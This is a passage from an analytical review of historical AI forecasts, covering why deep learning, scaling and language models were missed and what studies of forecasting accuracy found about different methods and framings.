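Hardware alone was not sufficient. The fastest supercomputer passed Moravec's 10^14 in 2005, but no program for it could hold a conversation. That took another 15 years or so, during which researchers found better ways to train deep networks, invented the transformer and learned to use text from the web. A forecast based only on the power of the fastest computers would have been far too early. Moravec avoided this error partly because he mistakenly believed that AI had to wait for $1,000 machines.

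McCarthy was further from the truth, though. The computers he thought adequate ran about a million instructions per second, and at that speed training GPT-3 would take about ten billion years. The basic method for adjusting a network's parameters dates from the 1980s or earlier, and it became much more useful when researchers applied it to bigger networks with more data. Even the transformer mattered largely because it ran well on parallel chips.

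Moravec and Legg had a better answer to the objection than claiming that hardware is enough. Legg wrote that faster computers help researchers search for the right algorithms and let them use inefficient ones. A team that can train a network in a week can try 50 ideas a year, while a team that needs a decade must wait that long to learn whether its first idea works. On this view, progress in algorithms depends partly on computing power, so a forecaster can use the growth of computing to estimate when the search will become practical without knowing which algorithms it will find.

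The weakest evidence for the argument is in robotics, Moravec's own field. A household robot could now carry, or reach over the internet, as much computing power as he thought a human brain had, but it still can't do most housework. Developers of language models had centuries of writing to train on, while nobody had kept comparable records of how people move their hands to fold laundry.

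## Why deep learning, scaling and language models were missed

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg came closer than any committee to describing how AI would advance, but they also missed part of it. The table shows how close each group of exercises came to predicting three central developments. "Named" means that at least one exercise described the method itself, under any name. "Implied" means that someone described part of the method as a way to make machines more capable. Forecasting only the result, such as a machine that converses, does not count.

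| Group | Deep learning | Scaling | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Delphi surveys | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| US national security reports | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| EU scenarios and British foresight | Implied | Implied | Absent |
| Company forecasts | Implied | Implied | Absent |
| Pew and Elon surveys | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| AI and language researchers | Implied | Implied | Named |
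| Forecasts from computing power | Named | Implied | Implied |

These marks are generous because each group gets the mark of its best member. The marks for the Pew and Elon surveys are based on only a few written comments. Legg named an early form of deep learning. Och and Ney named language models, but only as one part of a translation system. Nobody fully described scaling. Och and Ney had measured steady gains from more text, and Moravec expected learning to improve with more computing power, but neither predicted regular gains from increasing data, computing power and network size together.

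Much of the evidence was already in print, though it was scattered among papers that few forecasters would have read.

### What more text could do

In 2001 most researchers tested language programs on collections of a million words or less. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted a better grammar checker. Their programs had to fill a gap in a sentence by choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Before trying to invent a better method, they trained four simple existing ones on up to a billion words, 1,000 times more than anyone had used for this task. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the text grew tenfold, and it was still rising at a billion words.

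Filling in a hidden word is a small version of what a language model does, and the right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it. Banko and Brill considered this a lucky feature of their task. They expected most other problems to need labels written by people, and recommended building larger labeled collections.

They also tested a cheaper method, having programs label new text themselves. For "then" and "than", this raised accuracy from 96.2 to 97.2 percent with 100 million words, but accuracy fell to 95.9 percent with 500 million. With correct labels for the whole billion words, accuracy reached 98.8 percent. A careful reader could have concluded that unlabeled text had limited use. The following year, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* reported that even a billion words were too few to estimate reliably how often some words occur.

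Franz and Brants (2006) of Google announced in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* that anyone could order six DVDs of word-sequence counts from just over a trillion words of web text. They had found that "there's no data like more data". *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described Google models that were trained on up to two trillion words and stored as many as 300 billion short word sequences.

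Google's model was trained on two trillion words, roughly seven times the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. That text was not enough on its own. The model helped with translation but could not hold a conversation, because it only counted short sequences of words and had no way to learn that two differently worded sentences mean much the same.

In 2009, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made the best-known argument for data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. One of their examples, a program that fills gaps in photographs with pieces of other photographs, did poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on and well with millions. They advised researchers to learn from unlabeled data, which is how language models get most of their training. But they thought abstract representations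 were hard to learn and check, so they also advised researchers to rely on the words themselves, whereas language models work by learning abstract representations.

The article was easy to find. Within about a week, The Noisy Channel's *the unreasonable effectiveness of data* (2009) had collected four blog posts about it, including a furious one.

### What networks could do

A separate group of researchers had a method that could learn similarities in meaning, but used it on a small scale. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word. The network learned to represent each word as a list of 30 to 100 numbers, with similar lists for words that play similar roles. Unlike a model that only counts word sequences, such a network can learn from "The cat is walking in the bedroom" to assign a higher probability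 to "A dog was running in a room", even if nobody has written the second sentence before.

The researchers measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. After training on 800,000 words of varied English, the network scored 252, compared with 312 for the best model based on counts. After training on 14 million words of news, it scored 109, compared with 117. Both of the network's scores were obtained by averaging its predictions with those of a simple counting model. The news version had about 12 million parameters, while GPT-3 has nearly 15,000 times as many. Training the news version for five passes through the text took three weeks on 40 processors.

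A skeptic in 2003 could have noted that the network's advantage shrank from 24 to about 8 percent when the text grew, and predicted that it would disappear with a billion words. The two results are hard to compare because the texts differed and the researchers ended the second run early. Still, at the time they were a reason to doubt that neural networks would benefit most from huge amounts of text.

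*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) presented a way to train deep networks one layer at a time. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the network got 1.25 percent wrong, compared with 1.4 percent for the best support vector machine cited in the paper. The difference was 15 digits, on a task that machines already did well. The network had 1.7 million connections, while Hinton (2005) estimated that the brain uses about 10^13 for vision, or six million times as many.

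Graphics processors made larger networks practical. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) showed that a graphics card could train deep networks up to 70 times faster than a dual-core processor. Comparable networks in earlier papers had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, but this paper's had about 100 million. Training a network of that size took around a day instead of several weeks.

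They also connected the two lines of research, citing the results of Banko and Brill and of Brants and colleagues as reasons to expect large gains from bigger networks and more data. This is most of the argument for scaling, published three years before the ImageNet contest. But their experiments measured speed on patches of photographs and did not show that a bigger network could do anything new.

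Shortly before that contest, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) described a network with a billion connections. It learned to detect faces from 10 million unlabeled images, using 16,000 processor cores for three days. These experimental networks grew from 1.7 million connections in 2006 to a billion in 2012, or almost threefold a year. Anyone could have plotted this growth in 2012, but it would have been hard to know beforehand which networks to include.

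### Whether the signals were too weak

One explanation for the omissions is that nothing before the ImageNet contest would have convinced a sensible outsider of deep learning's promise. Most machine learning experts were surprised too. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, write that many considered deep networks impractical to compute and theoretically inelegant. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) reports that rival techniques matched their results in various applications using much less computing power.

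According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), researchers also misapplied statistical learning theory and concluded that very large networks would inevitably overfit, that is, fit their training examples too closely and do badly on new ones. Someone who believed this would have thought it a mistake to build a network with 100 million parameters.

The evidence for learning from data was much stronger than the evidence for deep networks. Statistical methods had clearly won a German comparison of translation systems in 2000, and Banko and Brill had shown that four different methods improved when trained on more text. Deep networks also had a strong result before ImageNet, in speech recognition. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) reports that researchers in that field realized between 2009 and early 2012 that deep learning could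 bring major advances.

Weak signals therefore explain why almost nobody named deep learning before about 2009, but not why a study written in 2006 or 2008 would ignore machine learning altogether.

### Who sat on the panels

Another explanation is that organizers chose experts whose careers depended on older methods. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes how supporters of rule-based AI long "mocked and ostracized" work on neural networks. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, once asked a speaker how "an intelligent young man" like him could waste his time with neural networks. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that leading figures in the audience objected that the winning ImageNet network's result was impossible when it was presented in October 2012.

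Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, and measured how closely each person's new papers resembled their old ones. Researchers who had been successful, or who worked in established teams, changed direction more slowly. After 2012, each ten-point increase in similarity, on a 100-point scale, was associated with a citation rank about two percentile points lower.

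If successful researchers were slow to change after the evidence was public, a panel chosen for its members' reputations would probably not have anticipated the change. This evidence is indirect, though, because the study did not cover foresight panels. Also, a researcher who continues with an old subject may still believe in a new method.

Neural network researchers were also easy to find. Cardon and colleagues found that work on neural networks had overtaken rule-based AI in citations by the mid-1990s. Their search included any paper that mentioned an artificial neural network, so it probably counted many engineers who merely used one. Even so, organizers could easily have invited an expert, and some did. Britain's Cognitive Systems project had Tarassenko and Willshaw. Andrew Ng sat on the AAAI panel that met in February 2009, the year he and two coauthors published their work on graphics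 processors. But neither group told its readers that deep networks might soon become the dominant approach to AI.

The choice of experts also can't explain what the generalists missed. RAND's specialists and Coates's team surveyed all of technology and had no obvious stake in any one approach to AI. Entrenched experts probably made some reports worse, but inviting a few supporters of neural networks would not have been enough, because their view could still have been lost when everyone's opinions were summarized.

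### Lists of separate uses

Most exercises divided the future into products or tasks, such as a translator, a tutor or a program that summarizes documents. They had no entry for a general method, so nobody could give it a date or rate its importance. In 1992, for example, Japan's experts rated an assistant, a tutor and a brainstorming partner separately, and all three below average. They were not asked about a single machine that did all three jobs, which they might have rated higher.

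Language researchers already divided the subject this way, with separate tests for separate tasks, such as identifying the grammatical role of each word or sorting documents by topic. Banko and Brill complained that the field mostly compared methods on fixed and fairly small collections of text. A committee that asked these researchers for topics would naturally have received a list of tasks.

Exercises without lists did not do much better on the mechanism of AI, which suggests that the lists were not the main problem. ISTAG's team wrote stories, and Britain's Cognitive Systems project reviewed the science. Both got a partial grade for mechanism, the same as BT with its hundreds of short entries. The AAAI panel was free to discuss anything and got a miss. Müller and Bostrom asked directly about general methods, and more respondents chose cognitive science than neural networks.

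Lists better explain the poor marks for weight, because they split one general technology into modest products, such as RAND's robotic scientist. Lists also help to explain why even people who foresaw conversation, translation and tutoring rarely expected one system to do all three. But nobody would have learned how to build that system from a better questionnaire.

### An unwelcome word

Earlier disappointments had also made people reluctant to talk about AI. The term had disappeared from Japan's surveys by 2010, and many companies had avoided it for years. A foresight panel that wanted to look serious had a reason to write about sensors, robots or the internet instead.

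However, reports that used the term freely did not do better on mechanism. The joint survey by Japan and Germany and BT's timelines both expected a great deal from AI, but the survey got a miss on mechanism and BT's timelines got only a partial. The specialists polled at the 2009 conference on AGI were not embarrassed about AI, and they also got a miss.

Cardon and colleagues point out that researchers at the time did not always count neural networks as part of AI. If a ministry had added more AI topics to its list in 1997, many would probably have been about hand-written rules. AI's bad reputation lowered its ranking, especially in Japan, but had little to do with the failure to foresee how it would advance.

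### What was visible and left out

Some developments were impossible to foresee in useful detail. Nobody in 2005 could have described the transformer, and forecasters had no good reason to expect that a network trained to predict the next word would learn to write programs and help with proofs. The timing of these advances also depended on how much companies would decide to spend.

By 2001, it was already clear that hundreds of billions of words were available online and that simple programs kept improving as they learned from more text. By 2007, Google had built language models from trillions of words. These facts supported a modest forecast that programs learning from examples would continue to replace hand-written rules and would spread from speech and translation to other uses of language. This forecast would have been right, and a report could have made it without choosing between neural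 networks and rival methods.

The cost of encoding knowledge by hand was also visible. Halevy and colleagues cited a project that had spent $10,000 a page encoding the knowledge in a chemistry textbook for computers. At that price, encoding the trillion pages then on the web would have cost $10 quadrillion, more than 100 times the world's yearly economic output. Machines could therefore use most human knowledge only if they learned to read ordinary text.

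Neither RAND's 2006 study nor the National Intelligence Council's 2008 study forecast that machines might learn from the growing supply of data. RAND's specialists had foreseen that growth and needed only to add this point. By 2009 a broad study could also have listed deep networks as a wild card, and a short paper by Raina and colleagues would have been enough to justify the entry.

Before 2012, a report for general readers could reasonably leave out language models. Language researchers used them every day, and Bengio and colleagues had built one from a neural network. But the models were components of other systems, and there was almost no sign that one could become a product on its own.

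### The case for leniency

Defenders of the early reports have a strong case that it is unfair to expect any of these items in a report of 2000, because nearly all the evidence came later. Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent presented a first version of their neural language model, under the same title as the later paper, only at the end of that year. Banko and Brill published in 2001, and graphics cards were not yet a practical way to train large networks.

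Neural networks were also just one of many methods that sounded equally promising at the time. Expert systems, genetic algorithms and computers based on logic had all attracted enthusiastic supporters, and all had disappointed. A panel that picked neural networks in 2000 would have been right mainly by luck, so a grader should not reward that choice or penalize panels that did not make it.

Even the researchers who produced the later evidence often drew the wrong conclusion from it. Banko and Brill wanted more labeled text, Halevy and colleagues distrusted learned abstractions, and Och and Ney thought the real skill lay in building better models. It is unreasonable to expect an official surveying experts to foresee what these researchers missed in their own results. An official who ignored most experts because of a hunch would usually produce a worse report, even if the hunch was right about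 AI.

This case is convincing for deep learning and language models, so their absence from a report of 2000 is weak evidence that its writers were incompetent. The case is weaker for scaling, because Moravec had already linked learning to faster computers in 1998, and a panel could have reported that trend without accepting his dates.

The defense also weakens with every year after 2000. It applies almost completely to Japan's 1997 survey, only in part to RAND's 2006 study, and, on learning from data, hardly at all to a report published in December 2012.

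None of this changes the marks for mechanism, which measure how well a report could guide research, not whether its authors were to blame.

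## Which methods and framings aged best

The twenty exercises and forecasters graded so far are too few to show which forecasting methods work. Other researchers have graded larger samples of forecasts about technology in general, from computers to weapons, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

### A thousand forecasts, checked for the Pentagon

The largest sample comes from the Tauri Group, a consultancy that studied old forecasts for the US defense department. Its first round covered 310 forecasts. For the second, which Carie Mullins wrote up in 2012, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, according to the trade website New Space Economy. They dropped 187 as too vague or incomplete to assess and checked 1,055 of the rest against later evidence.

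*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a journal article from the same project, tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 had to come true between 2007 and 2013.

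Kott and Perconti report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) that, by this rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer-range forecasts did. The longer-range forecasts did worse even though the rule gave them a wider margin. But Fye's team excluded horizons of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14 percent is weak evidence about a 1997 forecast for 2025.

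Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, but the events that experts forecast came about most often. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Six of the eight methods did better than a random guess, according to New Space Economy, but the Tauri Group could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

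It makes sense that extrapolating trends worked better than asking experts. Experts know what is feasible and who is working on it, but when a technology arrives also depends on money and demand. However, forecasters can only extrapolate a trend where someone has kept measurements, and those subjects may have been easier to forecast.

### Why one study found 14 percent and another 76

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favorable result, an average accuracy of 76 percent. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from a magazine article, a think tank's report, a book, an Army study and a novel, all dating from 1991 to 2000. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments, giving partial credit for forecasts that were partly right.

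Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti only required that by 2020 someone, somewhere, had built and tested the system, put it on sale or used it, even as an experiment. Suppose a forecaster in 1996 expected a robot scout by 2020 and an army first tested one in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, but the Tauri Group would count it as wrong because the test fell outside the range it would accept, 2013 to 2027. Some forecasts in the collection also contradicted each other. One source said that no aircraft would carry a laser weapon, while two others expected lasers that could destroy another aircraft.

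They also did not count omissions, though they considered them as serious as false forecasts. This is a large gap for AI, because a list of 81 mostly correct statements could leave out deep learning without lowering its score.

Their most useful result is that forecasts about sensing, communication, computing and command were 87 percent accurate, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles were 65 percent accurate. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.004).

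Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had already found a similar split in Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts of 100 innovations by the year 2000. About 80 percent of the computer and communication forecasts were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright argued that forecasters could see where computers were heading because they were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable.

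Muehlhauser also uses a second list to argue that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They called the 25 innovations on it less likely than their main 100, and gave them even odds "give or take a factor of five", which means a chance of up to 83 percent. They must therefore have thought each of the main 100 was more than 83 percent likely.

### Luu against Karnofsky

Two writers disagree about whether futurists predict well. Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. The business author Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent, Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score.

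Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether long-range forecasts about AI deserve attention. The research group Arb Research graded forecasts from old nonfiction by three science fiction writers for him, and he concluded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that their record seems fine. The table shows their forecasts for 30 or more years ahead. Karnofsky left out ambiguous forecasts and near misses, and the last column counts them as wrong.

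| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Luu objects that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb marked some passages as correct that were not forecasts, including a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sports. But counting near misses as misses lowers the score by only three to nine points, and Luu concedes that all three writers would still do much better than the futurists. So the choice of forecasters explains more of the disagreement than the near misses do. Nobody has regraded all the other forecasts, so it is unclear how much Luu's stricter reading of them matters.

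Neither Luu nor Karnofsky chose people for having been right. Luu's futurists were known for their predictions, and making bold claims is a good way to become known. Karnofsky's three were famous for their stories, so their fame depended less on their forecasts.

Strict grading matters more for Kurzweil. Karnofsky and Luu both used the same volunteers' grades of his forecasts for 2019, but counted them differently. Karnofsky combined "true" and "weakly true", which made up 24 percent of the judgments, while "true" alone made up 12 percent. Luu averaged the grades for each statement, and just 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". The same grades can thus give a score of 24, 12 or 3 percent. The lowest score is harsh, because a few dissenters can pull a statement down to "weakly true" even if most graders called it true. Averaging also softens the failures, since 52 percent of the judgments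 were "false" but only 32 of the 105 statements rounded to "false".

A score also depends on how hard the forecasts were. Arb rated difficulty by how far each forecast departed from what people thought at the time. On the difficult forecasts, Clarke was right 58 percent of the time, Asimov 48 percent and Heinlein 6 percent. Clarke's and Asimov's results are impressive, but the graders were guessing decades later how surprising each forecast had been. Luu similarly complains that Kurzweil's few correct forecasts were mostly dull, such as the continued spread of hearing implants.

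Few of these forecasts were clear enough for a demanding test. Most had no date, so Arb usually used the writer's average time horizon instead. Only 25 of the 458 forecasts in the table were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated. Muehlhauser's 2019 review had the same problem.

Luu also looked for people who had predicted well. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right, and Microsoft's leaders foresaw in the 1990s that the web browser would become a platform for other software. Luu thinks they succeeded because they knew their subject in depth and studied their own mistakes. This is plausible, but Luu picked these people from memory because they had been right, so we can't tell from them how many equally knowledgeable people were wrong. For example, Luu notes that many people at Google wanted to invest heavily in deep learning in 2012, but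 a competitor with the same information failed to act for years.

### How the AI forecasts compare

The AI forecasts support the finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when. Nearly all the AI topics graded from Japan's surveys have at least partly come about, but mostly years later than forecast. In the 2009 poll of AGI specialists, the milestones reached so far all came years before their middle forecast dates.

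It is less clear that quantitative methods are better for predicting timing. Chip engineers forecast transistor density well but clock speed badly, and Kurzweil's forecast for a $1,000 computer was much worse. A forecaster can get a good date from a trend only if they also know what keeps it going and what might stop it.

The effect of forecast horizon on timing accuracy is hard to test here. IBM, which looked five years ahead, and the 1999 prospectus for US defense planners, which looked 26 years ahead, both got a hit for timing. Several of the timing hits also rest on only a handful of forecasts.

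The distinction between information work and physical work has aged best. Forecasts about both were often ten years too early, but most of the ones about information work eventually came true, unlike those about housework robots.

Method seems to matter most for predicting mechanism. Of the 20 graded, only Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg scored hits on mechanism, and all three worked from the growth of computing power. People remember these three partly for having been right, so it would be misleading to rely on the 1 in 1,140 chance that three hits distributed at random among the 20 would go to exactly them.

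Moravec and Legg drew on both charts and their knowledge of the research on how machines could learn. According to New Space Economy, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, concluded that methods combining numbers with human judgment are generally more successful, and the AI forecasts fit that conclusion.

### Five ways to pose the question

Forecasters also differed in what they asked about, and their questions had five main framings:

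- A named product, such as a handheld translator or an intelligent toaster.
- A human ability, such as summarizing a book or holding a conversation.
- A measured input, such as computing power per dollar.
- A social effect, such as the loss of certain jobs.
- A ranked list of the most important technologies.

Forecasts about nearly the same thing give the clearest comparisons. For 2012, IBM correctly forecast that a speech translator would be on sale, while Japan's experts wrongly forecast one as good as an interpreter. A product only has to reach the market, so its release date is easier to predict. But readers could learn little from IBM's forecast about how good machine translation would become.

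BT's 2005 timeline forecast that an AI would pass a school exam, which happened later than predicted. Its forecast that an AI would gain a degree has not come true, although AI can pass degree exams, because an institution must also agree to award the degree. The timeline's forecasts of legal rights for machines and an AI member of parliament failed for the same reason.

The table shows which framing did best on each of the four marks.

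| Mark | Best framing | Main evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Human ability | All seven exercises with a hit described machines that talk with people | Fairly firm |
| Timing | Named product within five years, measured input beyond that | IBM's translator; transistor density | Weak, with large errors elsewhere |
| Mechanism | Measured input, combined with learning | Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg | Moderate, because they are remembered for being right |
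| Weight | Social effect | BT expected AI to produce most new knowledge and change what people do for work | Very weak, with one good case |

Describing capability in terms of human abilities worked well because such descriptions don't depend on what the machine looks like. Japan's experts described a machine that summarizes documents, and a language model fits that description. RAND's "robotic scientist", by contrast, had to be a piece of laboratory equipment.

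The same framing makes timing harder to grade, because "as well as a person" can mean many things. It also doesn't specify a method, so Japan's surveys could predict a capability correctly but miss the mechanism.

Forecasts of measured inputs, such as transistor density, are easy to check but don't cover what computers will do. To predict that, someone has to add a claim about what more computing power makes possible, and that claim is usually the uncertain part. Moravec added one by estimating how many calculations a robot needs to do the work of the eye.

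Social effects were the hardest to get right in detail. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on many old predictions, finds that futurists were often too optimistic about dates, and much better at judging feasibility than at foreseeing long-term social consequences. EUISS makes the same point with products. The supersonic airliner Concorde worked but did not make enough money. Text messaging began as a side feature and succeeded at once. In AI, the National Intelligence Council was wrong about which workers would feel the change first.

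Forecasters did better when they asked what could go wrong with a specific machine, as ISTAG's team did with its phone-answering assistant, probably because they had a concrete situation to think through.

Social effects rank first by weight in the table only because a question about the whole economy allows for a technology with many uses. Pearson of BT was one of the few to ask such a question.

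Ranked lists did not score highest on any criterion, and they failed at their one purpose, picking out the technologies that would matter most. The lists by RAND and the National Intelligence Council left AI out, and Japan's experts rated AI assistants and tutors below average. The joint survey by Japan and Germany rated AI highly, but compared it with only seven other fields.

These comparisons are far from a controlled experiment. Most exercises mixed several framings, some copied from others, and one grader marked them all. The pairs from 2012 and from BT's timeline are better evidence than the totals because each pair shares a date or a forecaster.

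### Whether forecasters still expect too little

A recent review suggests that forecasters still underestimate AI, as the specialists polled in 2009 did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts from several sources, including superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting political events) and Todd himself.

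| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
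| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's two test forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical forecast was even further off. The largest error is in the last row, where the researchers' median answer in December 2024 was about 28 years too late. Todd did little better, giving a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

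Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, so skill at political forecasting evidently did not carry over to AI. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders had the most to sell, but they were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes in method. AI progress sped up in 2024, and because he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also measured gains in scores in percentage points rather than as multiples. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 percent, the same trend takes it to 8 and then 16, but counting in percentage points suggests 6 and then 8. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

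The review covers only 18 months, and its result supports a view Todd already held, since he had argued in March 2025 that AI as capable as people might well arrive by 2030. Most of the questions concern things that AI is good at and that a computer or an accountant can measure. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now. Todd's own revenue forecast may turn out too high.

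Another set of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by August, only one came true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four all overestimated how fast AI would progress, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. As with Luu and Karnofsky, the result depends largely on whose forecasts are included, because people get attention by making extreme claims. Five forecasts is also a very small sample.

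Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate how well AI will do on tests, but moving every predicted date earlier would not correct all forecasts. It would have made the 2009 specialists' forecasts more accurate and those in Japan's 1990s surveys less accurate.

AI programs can now make such forecasts too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a tournament that summer, a team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 programs did much worse. A single season can't show how well any of them would forecast 20 years ahead.
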